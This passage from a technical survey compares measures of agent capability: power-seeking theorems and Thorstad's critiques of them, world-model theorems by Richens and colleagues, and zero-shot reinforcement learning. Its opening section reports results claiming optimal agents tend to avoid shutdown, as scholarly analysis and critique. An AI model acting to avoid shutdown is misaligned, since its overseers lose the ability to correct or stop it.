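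### What a count of reward functions can show

Turner and colleagues also apply the permutation argument to actions, and conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown when the agent's only goal is to maximise its long-run average reward. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised this use of the argument in two papers. His main objection in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) is that counting rearranged reward functions does not show which reward function an agent will have.

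In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad considers two ways to read "most". From the agent's own point of view, rearrangements are irrelevant, because the agent acts on the goals it has, including any uncertainty about them. From an outside observer's point of view, the claim would be that the designers or the training could easily have produced a rearranged goal. That may be true, but the theorem doesn't show it, because it doesn't account for the designers, who are trying to choose a good reward function. Thorstad calls this problem "motivational inertness".

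Thorstad gives the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make robbery the better choice, so harm is best in half of the possible arrangements of values. If the person could also blackmail or murder her, harm would be best in three quarters of the arrangements, but the person would be no more likely to hurt her. He argues that the number of bad options is likewise weak evidence of what an agent with some moral understanding will do.

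Another objection concerns how to count states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In the robot's case, the basement could have ten identical cells. If every location has an independent reward with the same continuous distribution, a very patient robot in the hall then goes down for 10 out of 13 reward functions instead of 1 in 4. If we accept this result, we can easily make agents harmless by offering them a Dreamland. Replying that a sensible agent would see the cells as equivalent means giving up counting states as separate possibilities.

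Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They acknowledge that their "vote" gives each rearrangement equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice. They also accept that designers try to specify good reward functions, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. A later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli suggests that different reward settings in training would give agents different internal goals, so one could count over training settings instead. Thorstad answers that this is a conjecture and needs its own argument.

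The best reply to Dreamland would be to restrict the rearrangements. If all ten cells must have the same reward, they count as one option, as in the third row of the table of doors, and the robot again stays upstairs for three quarters of reward functions. This restriction is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about which differences an agent would care about, and the dynamics alone don't determine that.

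Thorstad is therefore right that the count is not a forecast. If 18 of 24 arrangements favour the laboratory, a designer who can see which six favour the basement can easily choose one of them. This would be harder if the designer could control the rewards only roughly. The count does support the more modest conclusion that an optimal agent can avoid shutdown without any survival instinct.

### Comparing the two symmetries

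Both remedies prevent a result from depending on an arbitrary label. Alexander and Hutter restrict the weights so that neither sign of reward has an advantage. Their approach gives every agent a score and fixes the zero point, but most of the ranking still depends on the choice of machine. Turner and colleagues allow any distribution of rewards but make claims only about most of its rearrangements. Their approach can rank two positions without a particular distribution of rewards, but it doesn't measure how much they differ, and it can't compare positions when neither has a copy of the other's options.

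Requiring symmetric weights also doesn't fully determine the result. The weightings in the first three rows of the eight-door table are all symmetric across the doors, but extra doors help under only one of them.

More symmetric weights can make a measure worse, especially one that scores agents. Hibbard's equal weights treat environments more evenly than weights based on any universal machine, but they give all agents the same score because there is nothing to learn. POWER avoids this problem, even with independent rewards, because it uses the best policy for each reward function and so assumes the rewards are already known. The weights therefore have to make the world predictable when scoring agents, but not when scoring positions.

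The choice of weights therefore has to come from outside the mathematics. For testing agents, Hibbard suggests environments written in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because the best predictions about the physical world use numbers. He would limit program length so that neither a few trivial environments nor a single favoured one could dominate the result. He also questions whether short programs deserve the most weight. Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, but in a test the programs are the problems an agent has to solve, and longer ones tend to be harder. Still, there is a reason to favour short programs if they are also the ones an agent is most likely to meet.

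The best justification for weights on reward functions would be evidence about which goals will arise. The owner of the robot's building may know that most jobs are in the laboratory and office, and could give those rooms more weight. Someone concerned about AI systems in general would need evidence about the goals that designers and training methods tend to produce. When there is little such evidence, one can try several plausible sets of weights and check which rankings hold under all of them.

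## What success across goals or across environments shows about an agent

The averages compared so far measure how well an agent or a position does, but not what an agent must know to do well. Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind address this. One, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), covers agents that pursue a fixed goal as the environment changes. The other, in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), covers agents that pursue different goals in a fixed environment. Both papers conclude that an agent that succeeds across a wide enough range must have learned a model of its world, but they mean different kinds of model. In this section, "environment" means the dynamics alone, except in connection with universal intelligence.

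### One goal in many environments

Suppose a robot has to bet on whether a lamp in the next room is lit. A correct bet earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns nothing. The room also contains a fan, which is usually on when the lamp is on and off when the lamp is off. This may be because the fan's circuit feeds the lamp, or because a light sensor starts the fan when the lamp is lit. Watching the room would not reveal which, but the difference matters once someone jams the fan.

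Richens and Everitt describe such a system as a *causal Bayesian network*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, plus the probability of each variable given its direct causes. They change the environment through *local interventions*, which alter one variable by a rule that ignores all the others. Forcing the fan on is an example. Mixtures that choose between interventions at random also count. The agent knows which intervention has taken place, but not what follows from it. (The theorem also covers agents that cope without this information, since they could simply ignore it.)

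The theorem assumes that the agent makes one decision, which does not affect the parts of the world that determine its utility, just as betting on the lamp does not light it. This excludes a robot that walks around a building. The theorem also assumes that the tester knows the utility function and that the best decision depends on the environment, because otherwise the agent could succeed without knowing anything. Finally, the agent's *regret*, the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the optimum, must be at most $\delta$ under every local intervention and every mixture of them.

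For an optimal agent, $\delta$ is 0. Richens and Everitt prove that, for "almost all" tasks of this kind, such an agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the whole causal network over the variables that influence its utility, including those it never sees. The exceptions require a precise coincidence, such as a variable that changes how much the utility fluctuates but not its average.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches its bet. Suppose the lamp is lit with probability 0.8 when the fan is forced on. The tester doesn't know this number, but sees the robot bet on "lit". The tester now forces the fan on in every round and, with probability $1-q$, also forces the lamp off. The lamp is then lit with probability $0.8q$, so an optimal robot switches to "unlit" when this drops below 0.5, which happens when $q$ falls below 0.625. The tester sees where the robot switches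 and recovers the unknown probability as 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. A similar test with the fan forced off might give 0.1. Since the two results differ, the fan must influence the lamp, and the light-sensor explanation alone is wrong.

If the robot is imperfect, the tester can only narrow the probability to a range. With regret as high as 0.1, the robot may switch anywhere between $q$ = 0.56 and $q$ = 0.69, and the tester's estimate may lie anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. Halving the permitted regret narrows the range of estimates to 0.76–0.84. In general, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the permitted regret $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, and the tester may miss weak causal links.

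Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with one binary decision and two hidden binary variables. They recovered the networks from the agents' policies and measured how the errors depended on the permitted regret. These environments are no larger than the one in the fan and lamp example, so the experiment shows that the method works, but not that realistic agents are robust enough for it.

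They also prove a converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal network can find low-regret policies for any utility function over the same variables. An agent that has mastered one goal under every intervention therefore has the information it needs for other goals, even if nobody ever rewarded it for pursuing them.

The restriction to decisions that don't affect the world is the most serious one for reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expected that later work could remove it, because it mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, whose title suggests that someone has removed it.

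### Many goals in one environment

The second theorem does allow the agent to act on its world. Richens and colleagues assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state, and that the dynamics never change. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The robot's building fails this last condition because its stairs are one-way, but adding a return staircase would meet it.

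A goal in this theorem is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a goal might be "go to the laboratory, then push the door, and be in the corridor one step later". Richens and colleagues write these goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A goal's *depth* is its number of sub-goals. Goals can concern actions as well as states. The agent receives its goal as an input.

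The premise is that for every goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible policy. Let $p$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For example, suppose a stiff door opens on 80% of pushes. The table gives the largest possible error in the recovered probability.

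| Depth of goals | Always as good as the best policy ($\delta = 0$) | At least half as good ($\delta = 0.5$) | At least a tenth as good ($\delta = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.179 |
| 10,001 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.018 |

Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if the premise holds for long enough goals. For nearly optimal agents, the error shrinks faster, with one part proportional to $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ and another to $1/n$. The bound is weaker for rare events, so a very capable agent can still know little about them. If the door opened on only one push in a thousand, the permitted error for an optimal agent at depth 101 would be 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself.

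The proof again uses a switching point. The tester gives the robot a goal that it can achieve by pressing a red button and then having the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or by pressing a green button and having the door open more than $k$ times. When $k$ is 7, the green option succeeds with probability 0.68, so an optimal robot presses green. When $k$ is 8, the red option succeeds with probability 0.62, so it presses red. The tester concludes that the door opens on about eight pushes in ten. A robot that only has to be half as good as the best policy might not switch until $k$ is 9, so the estimate is less certain.

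This procedure uses only a few goals for each transition, one for each value of $k$. Richens and colleagues point out that the agent therefore doesn't have to succeed at every goal. Success at a small set of simple goals is enough to show that it has the knowledge to plan for any other.

The result fails for agents that look only one step ahead. If every action gives the same probabilities for the next state, any action is optimal for a goal about that state, so an agent can choose perfectly without knowing the probabilities. Richens and colleagues use this case to prove that a one-step agent's policy puts no limit on what those probabilities could be.

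#### The experiment

Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of their procedure. They generated a random world with 20 states and five actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. They then had each agent choose between pairs of goals and estimated the transition probabilities from its choices. The table gives the mean error in these estimates.

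| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 5,000 | 0.082 | 0.048 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More experience always helped, but deeper goals helped mainly when the agent already knew its environment fairly well. With a poorly trained agent, deeper goals mostly reveal its mistakes in more detail.

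The results need a baseline, such as a tester who estimates every probability as zero without questioning any agent. This tester's mean error would be exactly 0.05, because the probabilities of the 20 next states add up to 1 for each action in each state. Richens and colleagues describe their averages as covering all combinations of state, action and outcome. If that includes impossible outcomes, only the agents with at least 5,000 steps beat this baseline at depth 50. If the averages cover only outcomes that can occur, the baseline's error is at least 0.2, and every agent in the table beats it.

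The agents in this experiment planned with an explicit model, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore confirms that a tester can recover a model from an agent's choices. It does not test whether an agent built without a model acquires one, a question the theorem addresses.

The theorem is limited to the information in a policy and does not cover how the agent uses it. Ned Block's conversation machine looked up its replies in a table, and one could imagine a similar table that lists the right action for every goal and history. An agent that used this table would satisfy the theorem's premise, so a tester could extract a world model from it, even though the agent would never simulate anything. Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown that agents use their models for planning.

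### Which kind of breadth requires more knowledge

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose the robot can see the fan and the lamp at every step and knows the probability of each combination at the next step, given its own action. It can then plan for any goal that concerns them. But if the fan and the lamp always change at the same moment, the robot can't tell from these probabilities which one controls the other. It doesn't need to know this as long as nobody tampers with the room. If someone disconnects the lamp, the robot's predictions about the fan may be wrong.

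The argument combines theorems about two settings, one where the agent can't influence the world and one where it can, so it is more a well-supported comparison than a theorem. The gap also concerns only causes and effects within a single step. The transition probabilities already contain the effects of the agent's own actions, and Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge an agent needs to serve many goals.

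"New environments" also means something narrower here than in universal intelligence. Richens and Everitt modify one system and let the agent know about each modification, whereas Legg and Hutter put the same policy into unrelated worlds without telling it which one it is in. Such a policy can't start with an accurate model of every world it might face, so it needs a good way to learn. Neither theorem shows that an agent with high universal intelligence begins with a model of any particular world.

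### A guarantee for every case or a good average

The theorems are also hard to apply to the measures in this comparison because both assume a guarantee that covers every case, either every intervention or every goal up to a certain depth. Universal intelligence and zero-shot test scores are averages, so an agent can score very well on them while failing completely in some cases. If it gets the best possible result on 99 of 100 equally weighted tasks and nothing on the last, its average is 99% of the optimum, but its worst-case failure rate is 100%.

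An average gives some guarantee about each case if the cases have known weights. Suppose an agent's average falls short of the average optimal value by $\varepsilon$. No shortfall can be negative, so in a case with weight $w$ the agent falls short by at most $\varepsilon/w$. With 100 equally weighted cases and an average shortfall of 0.001, it falls short by at most 0.1 in any one case.

A high universal intelligence score guarantees little about an agent's performance in a particular environment, because most environments have tiny weights. An environment with a complexity of 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. To rule out a shortfall of more than one half in that environment, an agent's score would have to be within half a billionth of the limit set by optimal values. Even AIXI generally fails to reach that limit. A distribution over a continuum of reward functions has a similar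 problem, since any single reward function has zero weight.

In the experiment by Richens and colleagues, the agents failed completely on at least one goal at every level of training and every depth, so the theorem gave no useful bound on the error of the extracted models. The models were still fairly accurate when the agents had low average regret, and their average error shrank with depth at about the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in the theorem. But the regret was averaged over the goals that the procedure used to estimate the transitions. If most of the weight were on other goals, an agent could perform well on average and still fail on the goals that would show it hadn't learned the transitions.

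The type of goal also matters for POWER. Turner and colleagues use reward functions that depend only on the current state, and an agent can succeed perfectly on all of these without a model. For example, if a robot is in a lift that moves between floors at random, whichever button the robot presses, then every policy is optimal for every reward function over floors. A robot that always presses the same button is therefore optimal for all of them, although it knows nothing about how the lift moves. The goals in the 2025 theorem would reveal this, because they can require the robot to press one button if the lift will visit the top floor often and another if it won't.

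POWER describes a position, not an agent's success. To learn about an actual agent, we have to test how well it performs on the reward functions that POWER averages over.

### How a zero-shot agent turns a reward into a policy

Zero-shot reinforcement learning provides such tests, because the agent receives its reward function only after it has learned about its environment. Recent papers often call these agents *behaviour foundation models*. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines one as a model for "a given dynamical system", so the environment stays fixed and only the goal changes.

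An agent can't store a separate policy for each of infinitely many reward functions. One solution uses *successor features*, which *Predictive representations* (2024) describes as predictions of the features an agent will encounter.

1. Describe each state $s$ by a short list of numbers, its features $\phi(s)$. In the robot's building, one feature could be 1 in the laboratory and the office and 0 elsewhere, and another could be 1 only in the basement.
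2. For a given policy, learn the discounted total of each feature that the robot will collect. From the hall, with $\gamma = 0.9$, going to the laboratory and staying there collects 9 of the first feature and 0 of the second. Taking the stairs collects 0 and 9.
3. Train a policy $\pi_z$ for every list of weights $z$, so that it is the best policy for the reward $\phi(s)\cdot z$.
4. When a reward function arrives, find the weights that fit it best and use the corresponding policy.

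After the second step, evaluating a policy on a new goal takes little computation. As *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) explains, the value of a policy for any reward of the form $\phi(s)\cdot z$ is the predicted totals multiplied by the weights $z$. If each state has its own feature, these totals are the visit counts that Turner and colleagues use to define POWER.

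With fewer features, the agent confuses some goals. Suppose the reward is 1 in the laboratory, 0.4 in the office and 0 elsewhere. The two features above can't distinguish the rooms, so the best fit gives 0.7 to both. A robot that breaks the tie by going left gets 9. If the two rooms' rewards were swapped, the fit would be the same, so the robot would still go left but get only 3.6. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), the agent avoids this problem if the features can express the reward function exactly, because the standard least-squares fit then recovers it and the policy is optimal.

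*Forward–backward representations* learn their features instead of relying on a designer to choose them. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) introduces two functions. The forward function $F(s,a,z)$ summarises where the agent will go if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi_z$. The backward function $B(s')$ summarises how a state $s'$ can be reached. Training adjusts them until their product matches the agent's discounted future visits to $s'$, relative to how common $s'$ is in the training data.

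Given a reward function $r$, the agent averages $r(s)B(s)$ over states from its data to get $z$. It then takes the action with the highest predicted value, $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$. If $F$ and $B$ match the visits exactly for every $z$, this gives the optimal policy for every reward function. In a finite world, an exact match exists if $F$ and $B$ have more entries than there are pairs of states and actions. Four locations and four actions make only 16 pairs, but a realistic robot has far too many and must use an approximation.

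Training still involves goals. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the method "pseudo reward-free" because it has to learn the policies and their visit predictions for sampled values of $z$, each of which represents a task.

One can also recover a world model from exact visit predictions. The visits that follow an action are the present visit plus $\gamma$ times the visits expected from the next state, so one can work backwards to the probabilities of the next states. Because it is designed to predict visits, a forward–backward agent in the random lift would learn how the lift moves, even though it could succeed at every reward function over floors without that knowledge.

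### Training on the average itself

Researchers usually test zero-shot agents on their average return over a set of tasks. They don't know which tasks will come up, so they train the agents on something else, such as accurately predicting which states they will visit. Ollivier shows that one can instead choose a prior, a distribution over possible reward functions, and train directly on the average return under it.

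This seems to require sampling complete reward functions, which would be hopeless in a large world. Ollivier avoids it for *Gaussian* priors, in which rewards follow bell curves. Under the simplest one, *white noise*, each state's reward is independent of all the others. If the agent summarises rewards by weights $z$ on its features, its average return is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_z}}\left[\phi(s)\cdot z\right],$$

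where $d_{\pi_z}$ is the share of discounted time that $\pi_z$ spends in each state. The weights $z$ follow a bell-curve distribution that depends on the features. Training then repeats a short cycle. It draws some weights, improves the policy for them, estimates where that policy spends its time, and changes the features so that the reward $\phi(s)\cdot z$ is higher in those places.

An earlier method, VISR, follows almost the same cycle, although it was designed for a different purpose, to make the agent's location informative about $z$. Ollivier finds that the two methods differ only in how they scale the features and weights, so VISR also comes close to maximising average return under white noise. Ordinary successor features implicitly assume white noise too, because under white noise the best policy for a summary $z$ is exactly the one that is optimal for the reward $\phi(s)\cdot z$.

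Ollivier considers three other priors. The *Dirichlet* prior favours rewards that change little between neighbouring states. The *goal-reaching* prior puts a reward on a single random state. *Scattered* rewards put random positive or negative amounts on several states. As the number of these states grows, scattered rewards approach white noise if suitably scaled.

The prior can change which features are best. Suppose the robot can store only one number about the reward function, a weighted sum of the rewards in the four locations. The weights could be 1 for the hall, 2 for the laboratory, 3 for the office and 4 for the basement, or they could be 1 for the laboratory, −1 for the basement and 0 for the rest. The table gives the robot's average return starting from the hall, using the best policy for each set of weights and $\gamma = 0.9$. For white noise, the rewards have mean 0 and standard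 deviation 1.

| What the robot knows | One location pays 1 | White noise |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with weights 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9.25 | 2.0 |
| Laboratory minus basement | 7 | 5.1 |
| All four rewards | 9.25 | 9.3 |

If only one location has a reward, the robot can identify it from the first sum and do as well as if it knew every reward. Under white noise, the same sum helps little, because many sets of rewards produce the same total. The robot does best to go to the basement when the sum is positive and stay in the hall when it is negative. From the second sum, the robot can at least learn which of two places is better. Which sum is more useful therefore depends on the prior, much as POWER depends on its distribution of reward functions.

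The white-noise column also illustrates a problem Ollivier mentions, that Gaussian priors tend to produce narrow features. No single weighted sum does better under white noise than comparing two locations, so an agent trained on this average would learn to ignore the other two. It would get the highest possible average but never go to the office, even if the office had an enormous reward.

Ollivier proposes mixing priors as a remedy. The average return under a mixture is the weighted average of the returns under its component priors, so training can alternate between them. A broad mixture is more likely to cover the tasks that arise, but someone still has to choose its components.

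### What the tests show about new goals

*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* compared many versions of zero-shot methods. Forward–backward representations, and successor features whose basic features come from how the dynamics connect states, scored close to agents trained on each task with its rewards. At least in the environments tested, an agent can therefore pursue goals it was never trained on without a large loss in performance.

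The tests still report averages. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026), for example, compares its method with forward–backward representations by the mean and standard deviation over 100 trials. Such scores can't establish the guarantee that the world-model theorems require, because an agent could always fail on a few reward functions and its scores would barely change.

In most of the tests, the agent is also told its goal before it acts, as in the version of the four-door game where it is told which door gives the reward. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, 2026) points out that this is impossible when the reward comes from a user's reactions, because the agent has to act before it can learn what the user likes. The paper proposes that the agent explore using the policies it already has, and treats the choice among them as a trade-off between gathering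 information and collecting reward.

*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach. Its agent tracks its uncertainty about the reward function and favours policies that would do well if the uncertain parts turned out to be good. On established zero-shot benchmarks, it identified and optimised an unseen reward function within a handful of episodes. These tests are closer to Legg and Hutter's setting, where an agent also learns its goal from rewards. The agent still has a great advantage, because it already knows the world and only has to learn the goal.

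That advantage disappears if the dynamics change. Suppose a zero-shot robot has mastered the original building and gets the maximum of 9 whether the reward is in the laboratory, the office or the basement. Someone then swaps the left and right doors. When told that the reward is in the laboratory, the robot goes left from the hall and ends up in the office. Its policy there is to return to the hall, where it goes left again, so it walks back and forth forever and gets nothing. The same happens when the reward is in the office. The robot still gets 9 when the reward is in the basement, so its average falls from 9 to 3. The much simpler "search" policy still averages 7.4, because it learns from its rewards.

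A high zero-shot score in one building doesn't show whether the robot would notice a change of building or keep walking as before. To find out, a tester would have to train the robot in several buildings, move it to one it has never seen, and give it a new reward function there. Varying the building and the reward function separately would also show which change caused a failure.
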